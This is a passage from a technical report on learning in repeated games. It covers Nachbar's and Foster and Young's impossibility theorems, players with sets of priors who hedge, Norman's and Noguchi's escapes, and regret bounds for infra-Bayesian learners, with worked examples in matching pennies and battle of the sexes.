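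As a result, her forecasts for heads run from below 0.3 to above 0.7 after every history. Since 1/2 is always strictly inside this range, she tosses a fair coin in every round under the maxmin rule, and so does a mismatcher with the same kind of set. The coin belongs to both A and B, these sets are diverse, and every belief in the credal sets can learn every strategy in A and B. Nachbar's theorem therefore doesn't carry over for myopic players. Each coin toss is a best response to some belief in the set, but no single belief justifies the whole sequence.

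The theorem carries over if the sets are rectangular. If we take the forecast furthest from the truth after each history, the belief that combines these forecasts also belongs to the rectangular set. If that belief learns, the whole range of forecasts must approach the truth, except perhaps on a vanishing share of dates. The same prior can then be least favourable after every history, so the argument covers myopic players and players who are only nearly optimal after each history. The large set isn't rectangular. Making it rectangular would add a belief that in every round expects a run of heads to end in that round, and that belief never learns.

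According to *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity*, earlier models by Massimo Marinacci and by Epstein and Schneider formalise the idea that uncertainty about the probabilities disappears as draws from an urn accumulate, and the person learns the truth. The paper presents a model of such draws in which the uncertainty can persist, to fit experiments in which people kept violating one of Savage's axioms. In a repeated game, a player may need persistent uncertainty to avoid Nachbar's result.

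### Coverage without prediction

Suppose we require only coverage, meaning that each player's set contains whatever strategy her opponent actually uses. Suppose also that both players have the vacuous set, and that A and B contain all strategies. Coverage holds because the vacuous set excludes nothing. A and B are diverse because they contain every pure strategy, and consistent because they contain every maxmin-optimal plan. So coverage, unlike learnability, is compatible with both of Nachbar's other conditions.

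B still contains the evil twin of each pure strategy. In matching pennies, though, the matcher's least favourable prior assigns probability one to the mismatcher tossing a fair coin. Under this prior she never learns to predict a twin, so she never has a reason to change her plan.

The contrapositive of the extended theorem shows that any set that satisfies consistency in this way must have a similar blind spot. Suppose M is below m, A and B are diverse, and A contains a maxmin-optimal plan. Then A also contains a pure strategy that imitates this plan and is a best response to the least favourable prior. If that prior could learn to predict the pure strategy's twin, the strategy would not be a best response. Nachbar remarks that his proof requires accurate forecasts only over a single sufficiently long stretch, not on nearly all dates. The least favourable prior must therefore never forecast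 the twin's play accurately over such a stretch. Players of this kind need some belief inertia to satisfy consistency, although philosophers usually treat it as a defect of imprecise probabilities.

Coverage also separates considering a strategy possible from being able to learn it, but Nachbar argues that if a player really thinks a strategy is possible, her prior should allow her to forecast it. Otherwise she might reach a point in the game where she wants to discard her updated belief and construct a new one.

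*fixed points in mortal population games*, a research plan from Kosoy's research stream at a training programme, proposes testing the hypothesis that infra-Bayesian agents will do better than Bayesian ones in repeated games. It also acknowledges that securing the maxmin payoff would not be very interesting, since a player needs to learn only her own payoffs to do it.

### The price in battle of the sexes

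In matching pennies, a vacuous set doesn't lower a player's payoff against an opponent who plays well, because the maxmin payoff of 0 is also the equilibrium payoff. In battle of the sexes, it lowers her payoff a lot. Suppose she prefers a concert and he prefers a football match. Each gets 2 if they meet at the event they prefer, 1 if they meet at the other, and 0 if they miss each other.

If she goes to the concert with probability p, she expects 2p if he goes there and 1 − p if he goes to the match. She is guaranteed the smaller of these, which is largest when they are equal, at p = 1/3, where both are 2/3. By the same reasoning, he goes to the match with probability 1/3. Each usually goes to the place they like less, to make up for the lower payoff there.

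They meet at the concert with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 and at the match with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. Each therefore earns

2 × 2/9 + 1 × 2/9 = 2/3

a round on average. If they took turns between the two places, each would average 1.5. Even if they always met at the same place, the less fortunate of them would get 1.

Their mistakes about each other are simple. Her least favourable prior has him going to the concert with probability 1/3, but he goes with probability 2/3 every evening. If she counted how often he went, she would soon notice this, and she would earn 4/3 a round by always going to the concert. But if he also counted how often she went and responded to what he found, he would always go to the match, and they would never meet.

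### How much a set can say

The last example shows why it is hard to make the sets more informative. Suppose each player replaces the vacuous set with a narrow range around the other's observed frequencies. Each set covers the opponent's play up to that point, but both players then change what they do, and neither set covers the new behaviour. A player's informative set has to cover the plan that the opponent will find optimal given the opponent's own set, which in turn has to cover the player's plan.

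Such pairs of sets exist. Suppose she believes that he goes to the concert on odd evenings and to the match on even ones for as long as she does the same, and she assumes nothing about what he does otherwise. He has the corresponding set about her. Her maxmin plan is to follow this pattern and, if they ever miss each other, to go to the concert with probability 1/3 from then on. This plan is optimal at every discount factor, because she can do no better on any evening than meet him, and breaking the pattern would guarantee her only 2/3 a round afterward. His plan is the mirror image, so each player's set covers the other's plan. They predict each other perfectly along the path of play and average 1.5 each a round.

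They give up diversity. Swapping "concert" and "match" in his plan produces a strategy that is just as simple, but her set rules it out. The players started with a shared convention, including an agreement about whose favourite comes first. This convention is much like the equilibrium that, according to Nachbar, single priors must contain from the beginning. The sets still require less agreement than an equilibrium between single priors, because neither player needs a definite belief about what the other would do after a missed meeting.

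A player can also hedge by putting half her weight on the convention and half on the vacuous set. With δ = 0.9, her maxmin plan is still to take turns until they miss each other. Against the worst possible opponent, she misses him on the first evening and then earns 2/3 a round, for a discounted total of 6. This is only slightly less than the 6.67 or so she could have guaranteed with the vacuous set alone. But if he expects to start with the match, they miss each other on the first evening and both fall back to 2/3 a round forever.

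Game theorists have also studied this problem in games played only once. *Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games* proposes a solution concept for players who follow Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. For repeated games, we would also like to know how players could arrive at suitable sets of priors without agreeing on them in advance.

Players who use the vacuous set cover everything but earn only the security payoff, while players who share a convention earn more but leave out simple alternatives. No known theorem provides a class of partial models between these extremes that is natural and diverse, covers the optimal play of its own users, and reliably earns them more than 2/3 in a game like this one. Kosoy and Pathak's unfinished search for a class that contains its own learners has a similar goal. It is still a conjecture that partial models make this search easier.

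### Norman's alternative: learning only optimal play

Norman keeps single priors but requires players to predict each other only when both play approximately optimal strategies from the sets. They don't have to be able to predict twins that hurt the player who uses them. In battle of the sexes, the twin of "always go to the concert" is "always go to the match". If the woman always went to the concert and the man followed the twin, he would get 0 every evening. If he learned to predict her and optimised, he would not keep doing this. Norman proves that his requirement is enough for play to approach an approximate equilibrium.

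To find out which games this rescues, Norman changes the definition of M so that the opponent can choose only among his own best responses:

M* = max over a of [ min over b in BR(a) of u(a, b) ],

where BR(a) is the set of actions that are best for him when she plays a. In battle of the sexes, his best response to the concert is the concert, so M* is 2, well above her minmax payoff of 2/3. In matching pennies, his best response to either side makes her lose, so M* is −1, still below 0.

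If M* is below m for both players, the impossibility returns, at least when they are impatient. In these games, an opponent whom Norman calls an "evil genius" can exploit a player's pure strategy while playing optimally himself. The condition holds in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, but not in battle of the sexes or in coordination games generally. Norman's negative result for patient players is narrower. It applies to games where M is below m, provided that every approximately optimal pair of strategies in the sets gives every action positive probability after every history.

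Norman also gives a positive example for coordination games in which a pair of actions is an equilibrium exactly when both players choose the same one. Each player knows that the other's strategy depends on at most the last k rounds, and considers all such strategies equally likely. If k is large enough, these strategies include approximately optimal ones that randomise until the players match and coordinate from then on. With probability one they eventually match, and each learns to predict the other. These strategies would do badly if the players never started coordinating, but that has probability zero when both use them. The players need to know k, because if they knew only that memory was finite, an opponent could keep producing new behaviour forever.

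Battle of the sexes is a game of this kind. Norman's players eventually meet every evening and earn a combined 3 per round, while two players with vacuous sets earn a combined 4/3. His proof shows that his players' behaviour is compatible with learning and approximate optimality, but not that players with these priors must choose it over other approximately optimal strategies.

Norman's other example, taken from Alvaro Sandroni, relies on more specific beliefs. In a coordination game with one outcome that is best for both players, each believes the other reciprocates cooperation. Always cooperating is then optimal for some discount factors, and each player becomes confident that the other will cooperate. This resembles the turn-taking convention above, except that each belief is a complete probability distribution.

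Norman's relaxation drops the requirement to learn strategies that no optimising opponent would use, but his players still learn to predict what actually happens. Players who ask only for coverage take every strategy into account but give up on predicting any of them. The two approaches help in different games. In matching pennies, Norman's condition doesn't remove the impossibility, but a vacuous set is enough for the equilibrium payoff. In battle of the sexes, Norman's players can learn to coordinate, while players with a vacuous set each lose more than half of what they would earn by taking turns.

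Single priors can also avoid Nachbar's theorem by violating a different part of his diversity condition, the requirement that every randomising strategy have a pure imitation in the same class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs such a class using reflective oracles, the idealised devices behind MIRI's earlier result, and the class contains approximate best responses to its own prior. So even the strict form of learning, in which players can predict every strategy they consider possible, doesn't by itself require replacing a single prior with a set.

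## Foster and Young's theorem and players who randomise to hedge

Players with single priors can escape Nachbar's theorem if their beliefs contain something like an equilibrium before the game begins. Foster and Young's theorem, from *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, rules out this escape. In their setting, the players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs, so neither can work out in advance which probabilities the other would use in equilibrium. The theorem puts no conditions on what the players believe.

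### The theorem

The theorem starts with a finite two-player zero-sum game in which every Nash equilibrium gives every action positive probability, as in matching pennies. Before play begins, a small random amount is added to each payoff of each player. These amounts are drawn independently from a continuous distribution on the interval from −L/2 to L/2, so L measures how uncertain the payoffs are. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only her own payoffs. They then play the resulting game forever, with any discount factors below 1.

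Each player has a rule that turns every history into a forecast of her opponent's play, and after every history her strategy must be exactly optimal given her forecasts. The forecasts can't depend on either player's payoffs, because she doesn't know her opponent's and can't use her own to predict what he will do, since he doesn't know them. The rule is otherwise arbitrary and needn't come from Bayesian updating. She learns to predict if the average squared error of her forecasts goes to zero.

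Foster and Young prove that if L is small enough, then for almost all payoff draws, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict. Play also fails to come close to equilibrium, in the sense that the distance between the players' actual probabilities and the nearest ones that occur in some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, averaged over time, doesn't converge to zero.

The result still holds if the game has additional actions that are strictly dominated, or additional players who each have a strictly dominant action. If the payoff errors are normally distributed, and so can be arbitrarily large, any finite game has some chance of becoming one in which prediction fails.

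The theorem even covers what Foster and Young consider the best possible beliefs. A player with these beliefs knows how each type of opponent would behave and correctly infers her opponent's likely payoffs from his actions. Her forecasts are then right on average over all the opponents she might face. But if half of them would certainly show heads and the other half tails, a forecast of a 1/2 chance of heads is off by 1/2 for every one of them.

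### Jordan's indifference argument

The proof builds on an argument that James Jordan published in 1993 for myopic players. Foster and Young explain it with a version of matching pennies played for prizes. The mismatcher buys the matcher an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. If the coins differ, the matcher buys the mismatcher a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes these prizes.

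Suppose both players predict well and the matcher is certain to show heads. The mismatcher expects this and shows tails. The matcher expects tails, so she should show tails too, which contradicts the assumption that she will show heads. The same kind of contradiction arises if she is certain to show tails, or if the mismatcher is certain to show either side. Two players who both predict well must therefore both randomise.

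But a player who maximises her expected payoff randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. Suppose the record of play leads the mismatcher to forecast heads with probability 0.127. He is indifferent only if

0.127 × u(buy cone) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink coke) + 0.873 × u(buy shake),

and there is no reason why his tastes should satisfy this equation exactly. Only finitely many histories are possible by any given round, so his rule can produce only countably many forecasts in the whole game. For each forecast, the tastes that make him exactly indifferent have probability zero, and countably many such sets still have probability zero together. So with probability one he never randomises, and in every round at least one player predicts badly.

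In matching pennies between myopic players, at least one player's forecast is off by nearly one half. A myopic player's choice depends only on whether her forecast is above or below her indifference point, which is close to 1/2. If both forecasts were off by much less than 1/2, both would be on the correct side, and each player would be best responding to the other's actual choice. That is impossible because one player wants to match and the other wants to mismatch. For patient players, Foster and Young claim in the published version only that substantial errors occur a positive fraction of the time, whereas in their preprint they claim that such errors occur in almost every round.

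### The proof for patient players

Patient players might coordinate on conditional plans that both can predict without either randomising. Also, whether a patient player is indifferent depends on her whole future, so one simple equation is no longer enough to determine it. Foster and Young address both difficulties by looking at long stretches of accurate forecasts.

1. If both players learn to predict, there are stretches of any length m in which all forecasts are very likely to be accurate.
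2. At the start of such a stretch, each player expects at least −L/2 a round, because she could toss a fair coin forever. The game is almost zero-sum, so their true payoffs add up to at most L a round. Since their forecasts are nearly right, their expected payoffs can't add up to much more. Neither player can therefore expect more than a small multiple of L.
3. Suppose the matcher were almost certain to show a particular side next. The mismatcher would predict this, win about 1 in that round, and could toss a fair coin ever after. If L is small, this is more than step 2 allows. So both players must randomise, and the same reasoning applies in each of the next m rounds, whatever happens in them.
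4. The matcher might then show heads in all m rounds, or tails in all m rounds, and both must be optimal if she plays well afterwards. Now raise both of her payoffs from showing heads by w. The first plan gains w in each of the m rounds, while any effect on later rounds is discounted by δ^m. If m is large enough, the difference in value between the plans always increases with w, so it is zero for at most one value of w. A continuous distribution gives this value probability zero.

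The failure to reach equilibrium follows from the same last step. When L is small, every equilibrium of the repeated game gives each action at least some minimum probability in every round. Players who stayed close to equilibrium would have to randomise for m rounds in a row, but their payoffs almost never allow this.

### Hedging without indifference

As described earlier, a maxmin player strictly prefers to randomise if a private coin toss can protect her and her indifference point lies strictly inside her range of forecasts. The following constructed, unpublished example shows that two such players can randomise forever.

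Let L be 0.4, so that each payoff can change by up to 0.2. Suppose the matcher gets 1.2 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, and all other payoffs stay the same. A real draw would change every payoff, but changing only one keeps the example simple. Heads now earns her 2.2q − 1 and tails earns her 1 − 2q, where q is the mismatcher's probability of heads. She is indifferent at q = 10/21, about 0.476. The mismatcher is indifferent when she shows heads with probability p = 1/2.

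After every history, each player believes only that the other's probability of heads in the next round lies between 1/2 − L/4 and 1/2 + L/4, here 0.4 and 0.6. Each player's set contains every opponent whose probability of heads stays within this range, even if it varies from round to round, so the sets are rectangular.

The matcher's expected payoff in a round is

q(4.2p − 2) + 1 − 2p.

At p = 10/21 the bracket is zero, and she gets 1/21, or about 0.048, whatever q is. (Her indifference point for q is also 10/21, but this is a coincidence of the example.) If she shows heads more often, the worst case is q = 0.4, where she gets 0.2 − 0.32p. If she shows heads less often, the worst case is q = 0.6, where she gets 0.52p − 0.2. Either way she gets less than 1/21, so 10/21 is her only maxmin choice. By the same reasoning, the mismatcher tosses a fair coin, which guarantees him 0. The true probabilities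 of heads are therefore about 0.476 for her and 0.5 for him, and each player's interval contains the other's probability.

To check that repeating these choices is optimal in the whole game, take the member of the matcher's set who shows heads with probability 10/21 in every round. Every strategy earns exactly 1/21 a round against him, so no strategy can guarantee more than

(1/21) / (1 − δ)

in total. Her hedging strategy earns this amount against every opponent, which makes it maxmin-optimal at any discount factor. It is also the only optimal strategy. If she departed from it after some history, her set would contain an opponent who shows heads with probability 10/21 everywhere else but picks the end of the range that hurts her there.

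The example works for almost every other payoff draw as well. A player's maxmin mixture always has the form

(2 + x) / (4 + x + y),

where x and y are each the difference between two payoff errors and so lie between −L and L. The largest value, at x = L and y = −L, is 1/2 + L/4, and the smallest is 1/2 − L/4. The indifference points have the same form and the same limits. So for any L below 2, both players hedge in every round with probability one, and each interval always contains the truth. No forecast in either interval is ever off by more than L/2, or 0.2 in the example. With single forecasts and the same payoffs, myopic players would be worse off. In every round, one of them would be off by at least 10/21, unless a forecast happened to fall exactly on an indifference point.

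The reduction to a single prior that extended Nachbar's theorem to sets doesn't do the same for Foster and Young's. The matcher's strategy is still a best response to her least favourable prior, under which the mismatcher shows heads with probability 10/21 in every round. But this is the probability that makes her indifferent between heads and tails, so it depends on her payoffs. A player in Foster and Young's model can't hold such a belief, because her forecasts can't depend on her own payoffs. The matcher's payoffs don't affect her set of priors, but they do affect which prior in the set determines her choice.

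Myopic players who use minimax regret can also hedge forever, but they need a wider range because their mixtures respond more strongly to their payoffs. With L = 0.4, a range from about 0.28 to 0.72 is wide enough. The matcher in the example would then show heads with probability 0.55.

### What happens when the interval shrinks

The hedging players never learn anything. After 10,000 rounds, the matcher will have seen heads about half the time, with a typical sampling error of 0.005. If she used this record to estimate q, she could be confident that it is above 10/21 and would show heads every time.

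Her interval has to contain 10/21 for her to hedge and 1/2 to cover the truth. These points are 1/42 apart, so no narrower interval can contain both. Under the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2, the interval is 2/(N + 2) wide after N rounds. Once N reaches 83, this width is less than 1/42, so either she has stopped randomising or her interval misses the truth.

She will probably have stopped randomising by then. Even if the mismatcher tossed a fair coin throughout, her indifference point would stay inside the interval only if 39 or 40 of the 83 tosses were heads, which has about a 16 percent chance. Once she shows heads every time, the cycles of fictitious play can begin. An interval that shrinks more slowly only postpones this. For example, a 95 percent confidence interval around the observed frequency becomes too narrow after about 6,800 rounds.

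The gap arises because a player who hedges chooses her mixture to protect herself, so it depends on her own payoffs, whereas her equilibrium mixture has to keep her opponent indifferent and so depends on his. In ordinary matching pennies, both mixtures are 1/2. With the perturbed payoffs, the equilibrium of a single round has the matcher at 1/2 and the mismatcher at 10/21, while hedging puts the matcher at 10/21 and the mismatcher at 1/2. If the hedging players are myopic, their play therefore never approaches equilibrium, as in Foster and Young's theorem.

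An extension of Jordan's argument, also unpublished, shows that this problem is general for myopic players in perturbed matching pennies. Suppose each player's forecasts form an interval that depends only on the history. There are countably many histories and so countably many endpoints, and with probability one none of them equals a player's indifference point. Each player then either hedges or shows one side for certain in every round.

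- If both hedge, the matcher's interval contains her indifference point. That forecast is off by the distance between this point and the mismatcher's actual mixture, and with independent payoff draws this distance is almost never zero.
- If only one hedges, that player's interval contains an indifference point near 1/2, although the other player's true probability of heads is 0 or 1.
- If neither hedges, they can't both be predicting well, for the same reason as before.

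In every round, at least one forecast in one of the intervals is thus off by at least a fixed amount. In the example, this amount is 1/42, compared with 10/21 for single forecasts. Sets greatly reduce the error that players can't avoid, but the two intervals can't both converge to the truth. This argument doesn't cover patient players, who could use conditional plans.

### Is hedging just approximate optimisation?

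While the mismatcher tosses a fair coin, the matcher could earn 0.1 a round by always showing heads, but she earns only 0.048. The mismatcher earns 0 and could earn 0.048. Each player is therefore within about 0.05 a round of a best response to the other's actual play. Foster and Young's theorem assumes that players optimise exactly, so one could argue that these players escape it only because they optimise less well, and that the sets of priors add nothing.

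There are two reasons not to equate hedging with approximate optimisation. First, a player who tolerates a loss of 0.05 may randomise but doesn't have to, whereas the maxmin rule requires one particular mixture. Second, the matcher can earn 0.1 only while the mismatcher doesn't respond. If both players reached the single-round equilibrium, the matcher would earn 1/21, the same amount that hedging guarantees her.

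It is harder to justify the players holding these sets. In Foster and Young's model, the players know the distribution of payoffs. If the matcher also knew that every possible mismatcher hedges, she could average their mixtures. Whatever the distribution, the average is 1/2, because x and y in the formula above are interchangeable. This is more than 10/21, so she would show heads from the first round. The example makes more sense if the players know only the range L and have no distribution to average over.

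Approximate optimisers can also do much better than the hedging players. In the working paper on bounded rationality discussed earlier, Noguchi adds a small bonus for randomising to each player's expected payoff. One example is a multiple of the entropy of her mixture, which measures how evenly it spreads probability. This bonus rises so steeply as she moves away from a pure action that she always gives every action at least some minimum probability. Her mixture then changes smoothly with the payoff difference between heads and tails, so she can randomise without being exactly indifferent.

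In the example, the loss from this can be very small. Suppose both players are myopic, the bonus is 0.1 times the entropy, and each forecasts the other's probability exactly. The matcher then shows heads with probability 0.502 and the mismatcher with probability 0.476, which is almost exactly the equilibrium. Each loses less than 0.005 a round compared with a best response, about a tenth of what the hedging players lose.

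### Learning by testing hypotheses

The calculation assumes accurate forecasts, but approximate optimisers can also learn to make them. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Foster and Young avoided the impossibility in their own theorem. Each player holds a hypothesis about her opponent, plays within ε of a best response to it, and replaces it when it fails a statistical test. For at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time, the players' strategies form an ε-equilibrium of the rest of the game. Players whose best responses depend on the opponent also learn to predict him to within ε. They need no prior knowledge, even probabilistic, of each other's strategies or payoffs.

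Foster and Young (2006) summarise the simplest version in *Regret testing*. The player assumes that her opponent uses fixed probabilities and compares them with the frequencies of his actions over the last s rounds. The article's new procedure doesn't involve prediction. Players ignore the opponent's actions and payoffs, yet their behaviour comes arbitrarily close to equilibrium in any finite two-player game, so reaching equilibrium is not evidence that players have learned to predict each other.

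No single prior corresponds to drawing new hypotheses at random. In Noguchi's solution, when observed frequencies contradict a player's current hypothesis, she uses her opponent's next few actions as random numbers to select a new one. These actions are part of the history, so the procedure is a fixed rule for turning histories into forecasts, and it corresponds to a single prior.

Because everyone always randomises a little, every sequence of actions can occur, so the players eventually adopt hypotheses close to an equilibrium. With probability one, they reject hypotheses only finitely often and therefore learn to predict each other. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. Noguchi concludes that Foster and Young's impossibility, unlike Nachbar's, depends crucially on players optimising exactly.

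The published article, Noguchi (2015), *Bayesian Learning, Smooth Approximate Optimal Behavior, and Convergence to ε‐Nash Equilibrium*, shows that for any ε, one fixed pair of priors is enough for all two-player games with slightly perturbed payoffs and all discount factors below 1. The result also covers games with more players. In Yang and Wu (2025), *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, players explore new hypotheses more often when their payoffs are low. In any finite game, they converge to the approximate equilibria in which the worst-off player's transformed payoff is highest.

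The hedging players do worse than these learners. They have to know the range L and trust their intervals before the game begins, and they can never narrow the intervals enough to find out what the other player is doing. But unlike the learners, they need no trial and error, because each is guaranteed the equilibrium payoff from the first round as long as the game is close to zero-sum.

### Equilibrium among players who dislike ambiguity

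In 1996, Peter Klibanoff's *Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games* proposed an equilibrium for players who follow the maxmin rule. Each player's strategy must be maxmin-optimal given her set, and her set must contain what the other player actually does. The hedging players meet both conditions in every round. So do players with vacuous sets in any game, including the couple who earn only 2/3 a round in battle of the sexes, because the definition does not require the sets to be informative.

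Kin Chung Lo's *Equilibrium in Beliefs under Uncertainty*, from the same year, imposes a stricter condition, that players expect only behaviour that is optimal for the opponent. This would rule out the example if the payoffs were known, because tossing a fair coin is the mismatcher's only optimal choice, and a matcher who expected only that would show heads.

With private payoffs, the requirement is easier to meet. For every probability between 0.4 and 0.6, some payoffs in the allowed range make it the mismatcher's maxmin mixture. In a single round, the matcher's interval therefore contains exactly the behaviour she can't rule out if she knows that he hedges. If each player expects the other to hedge, both arrive at these intervals, which in turn lead them to hedge.

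In the repeated game, the matcher's set also contains opponents who change their mixture from round to round, which no hedging player does. She could drop them and keep only coins with a fixed bias between 0.4 and 0.6, together with their mixtures. Belief inertia would then preserve the whole range after any record of play, so hedging forever would still be maxmin-optimal. But it would no longer be her only optimal plan. From the second round on, she could show heads with a probability equal to the mismatcher's observed frequency of heads so far. Against a coin with bias q, this earns her an expected

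1/21 + 4.2(q − 10/21)²

a round, which is never less than hedging and usually slightly more. If the mismatcher also began to respond to the record, however, he would no longer be a coin with a fixed bias, and her smaller set would no longer contain his strategy.

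## What infra-Bayesian learners are guaranteed against an unknown opponent

Players who hedge forever earn only what they can secure in the worst case, because they never use what they observe. An infra-Bayesian learner also guards against the worst case, but she considers several partial models of her opponent at once, some very specific and some vague, without trying to predict him fully. She tries to earn at least as much as she could have secured if she had known from the start which of her models were true.

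### What a partial model is worth

The *value* of a partial model is the highest average payoff that a player can secure against every opponent the model allows. For a model h,

V(h) = max over σ of [ min over τ in h of U(σ, τ) ],

where σ is her strategy, τ is the opponent's, and U is now the discounted payoff multiplied by 1 − δ, which turns it into an average per round.

For a very patient matcher who can toss coins, the model "he always shows heads" is worth 1. The model "he plays in pairs of rounds and repeats his first choice in the second" is worth 1/2, "he shows heads with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 in every round" is worth 0.2, and the vacuous model is worth 0. Several models can be true at once. Narrowing a model to fewer opponents never lowers its value, so she gains by finding specific models that are true.

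Her *regret* under a model is the model's value minus the lowest average payoff her strategy could earn against an opponent the model allows. Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) calls a class of models *learnable* if she can choose a strategy for each discount factor δ so that her regret under every model in the class goes to zero as δ approaches 1. Nachbar used the same word for accurate forecasts, but here it concerns only payoffs.

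A player can find such strategies with a prior over the models. The infra-Bayesian agent described earlier maximises a weighted average of worst cases, which amounts to minimising the weighted average of her regrets. Since no regret is negative, her regret under a model with weight ζ is at most this average divided by ζ. For example, if the average is 0.001 and a model has weight 0.01, her regret under that model is at most 0.1. When the class is learnable, some strategies make the average approach zero as δ approaches 1. Her strategies minimise the average, so they do too, and her regret vanishes under every model with positive weight.

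Kalai and Lehrer's grain of truth condition requires players to give positive weight to the exact strategy the opponent uses, but the infra-Bayesian learner needs only to give positive weight to some set of strategies that contains it. She always does if she includes the vacuous model, which is the set of all strategies. But her guarantee is only as good as the best of her models that contain the opponent's strategy. If only the vacuous model contains it, she is guaranteed no more than a player who never learns.

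In the simplest case, each model constrains the opponent separately in every round, whatever has happened before. Matolcsi gives a short proof that any class of such models is learnable. The player tracks the average payoff of each option, mostly plays the one with the best average so far, and tries the others less and less often. Suppose the matcher's options are heads, tails and a fair coin, and the mismatcher shows heads with a probability of at least 0.6 in every round but is otherwise unconstrained. In the long run, heads averages at least 0.2 a round for the matcher. If she mostly plays another option, its average must be at least as high. She therefore earns at least 0.2 a round on average in the long run, though she may never learn that the probability of heads is always at least 0.6.

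### Following the most valuable model until play refutes it

A player who models opponents with memory can't just average payoffs, because what she does now affects what he does later. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* proposes a learner for this case. Each of her hypotheses is a finite-state machine. For each state and each of her actions, it lists the actions the opponent might take, and both players' actions determine the next state. "He plays tit-for-tat" is such a hypothesis, and so is the model with pairs. The vacuous hypothesis has one state and allows the opponent any action in every round.

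The hypotheses contain no probabilities, so a single action that a hypothesis forbids refutes it permanently. But without probabilities, they can't describe random behaviour. If an opponent defects with a probability of 1 percent in every round, only hypotheses that allow defection in every round are certain never to be refuted.

The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses and a prior over them, and proceeds as follows.

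1. She finds the hypotheses that are consistent with everything she has seen.
2. Among these, she keeps those with the highest value.
3. She draws one of them at random, in proportion to her prior.
4. She works out the optimal policy under that hypothesis.
5. She follows the policy until the opponent does something the hypothesis rules out, and then returns to step 1.

For example, suppose the matcher has four hypotheses: always heads, always tails, pairs, and the vacuous one. The essay considers only policies without randomisation, so the values for a patient player are 1, 1, about 0 and −1, respectively. The mismatcher plays in pairs, starting with two heads and then two tails. If the matcher draws "always heads", she wins the first two rounds and loses the third, which refutes that hypothesis. The first round had already refuted "always tails", so she switches to the pairs hypothesis.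 She copies his last choice in round four and wins, and from then on she wins at least one round in every two.

The learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the opponent will do the worst that hypothesis allows. Either she gets at least the payoff she expected, or the opponent's play refutes the hypothesis and she never has to try it again.

### Why the learner loses only a limited amount

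Proposition 1 of the essay makes this precise. Suppose some hypothesis h on her list is true. Let |H| be the number of hypotheses, N the largest number of states in any of them, and R the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in a round. Her average payoff is then at least

V(h) − (1 − δ) × 3|H|N²R.

The proof adds up everything she could lose.

1. No play can refute h, because h is true. Every hypothesis she follows is therefore worth at least V(h), since otherwise she would have preferred h.
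2. While she follows a hypothesis, the opponent behaves as it allows. Divide these rounds into cycles, which begin and end in the same state of the hypothesis, and the rounds that connect them.
3. A cycle must pay about as much as the hypothesis is worth. If it paid less, an opponent could repeat it forever without breaking the hypothesis, and its value would have to be lower. The correction is at most NR per cycle, because the cycle may begin in a bad state and she needs up to N rounds to return to the starting state. There are at most N cycles per hypothesis, so the corrections add up to at most |H|N²R.
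4. The connecting rounds, the last round of each cycle and the rounds in which a refutation occurs number at most |H|(N + 1). She loses at most R in each.
5. After the last refutation, she follows one hypothesis forever, at a further cost of at most NR.

The essay rounds the sum up to 3|H|N²R. This is a fixed total for the whole infinite game, and multiplying it by 1 − δ averages it over the player's effective lifetime.

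In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, payoffs run from −1 to 2, so R is 3. With 10 hypotheses of at most 5 states, the total is 2,250. At a discount factor of 0.9999, the average loss is at most 0.225 a round. (The separate terms in the proof add up to 945, or about 0.09 a round.) At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 22.5, which exceeds the range of payoffs and so guarantees nothing.

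The bound gets much worse as the list of hypotheses grows. With two actions for each player, there are up to 20,736 ways to write down a hypothesis with two states, though many are equivalent or unusable. If she listed them all, the bound would guarantee a loss below 0.225 only if 1 − δ were about three in ten million or less. For a player with a single prior, expected forecasting errors grow only with the logarithm of 1/λ, where λ is the weight on the truth. This bound grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses, because she may have to try them one at a time, refuting each before moving to the next.

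Proposition 2 extends the guarantee to all of the infinitely many hypotheses of this kind by letting the list grow slowly as δ approaches 1. This requires a different strategy for each discount factor. The essay leaves open whether one strategy could work for all of them.

### The evil twin of this learner

Nachbar's evil twin is a natural test of this guarantee. The essay doesn't apply it, so the argument below is this report's own. Suppose the matcher uses the algorithm with 10 hypotheses of at most 5 states, including the vacuous one. The mismatcher knows her algorithm, and for now we assume he also knows which hypotheses she will draw. In every round he works out what she will show and shows the opposite.

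She loses every round, so his play soon refutes each hypothesis worth more than −1 to a patient player. After five rounds under a hypothesis with five states, some state must have occurred twice. If his play were still consistent with the hypothesis, the hypothesis would also allow an opponent who repeats the rounds in between forever. She would always lose to that opponent, so the hypothesis would be worth only −1. His play must therefore refute any hypothesis worth more than −1 within five rounds. After at most 9 × 5 = 45 rounds, she has only hypotheses worth −1 left, and she earns −1 per round from then on.

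This doesn't violate Proposition 1, which guarantees only the value of a true hypothesis, because every hypothesis on the learner's list worth more than −1 is false. In any game, a twin of this kind holds her to M, the most she can secure with a single action. In battle of the sexes M is 0, below the 2/3 she could secure by randomising. In the prisoner's dilemma she loses nothing, because M and her minmax payoff are both 0.

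Her random draws protect her only briefly. If the mismatcher doesn't know which hypothesis she drew, he can predict she'll do what most of the remaining candidates prescribe. Each time he is wrong, he eliminates at least half of them. With 10 candidates he can be wrong at most three times per draw, and she draws at most 10 times, so she wins at most 30 rounds in the whole game.

The twin is missing from her list for the reason Nachbar gave. To play against her in this way, he has to track which of the nine refutable hypotheses have failed and the current state of the rest. That can mean distinguishing about 10 million combinations, while each of her hypotheses has at most five states, so none of them can be her own strategy or its reverse.

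Randomisation would restore the difference between M and the minmax payoff m, but only if the value is also redefined so that the opponent chooses first, as he does in matching pennies. The essay lets his choice depend on her action in the same round, so he can wait for her coin to land, and tossing it is still worth −1. Under the redefined value, the vacuous model is worth 0.

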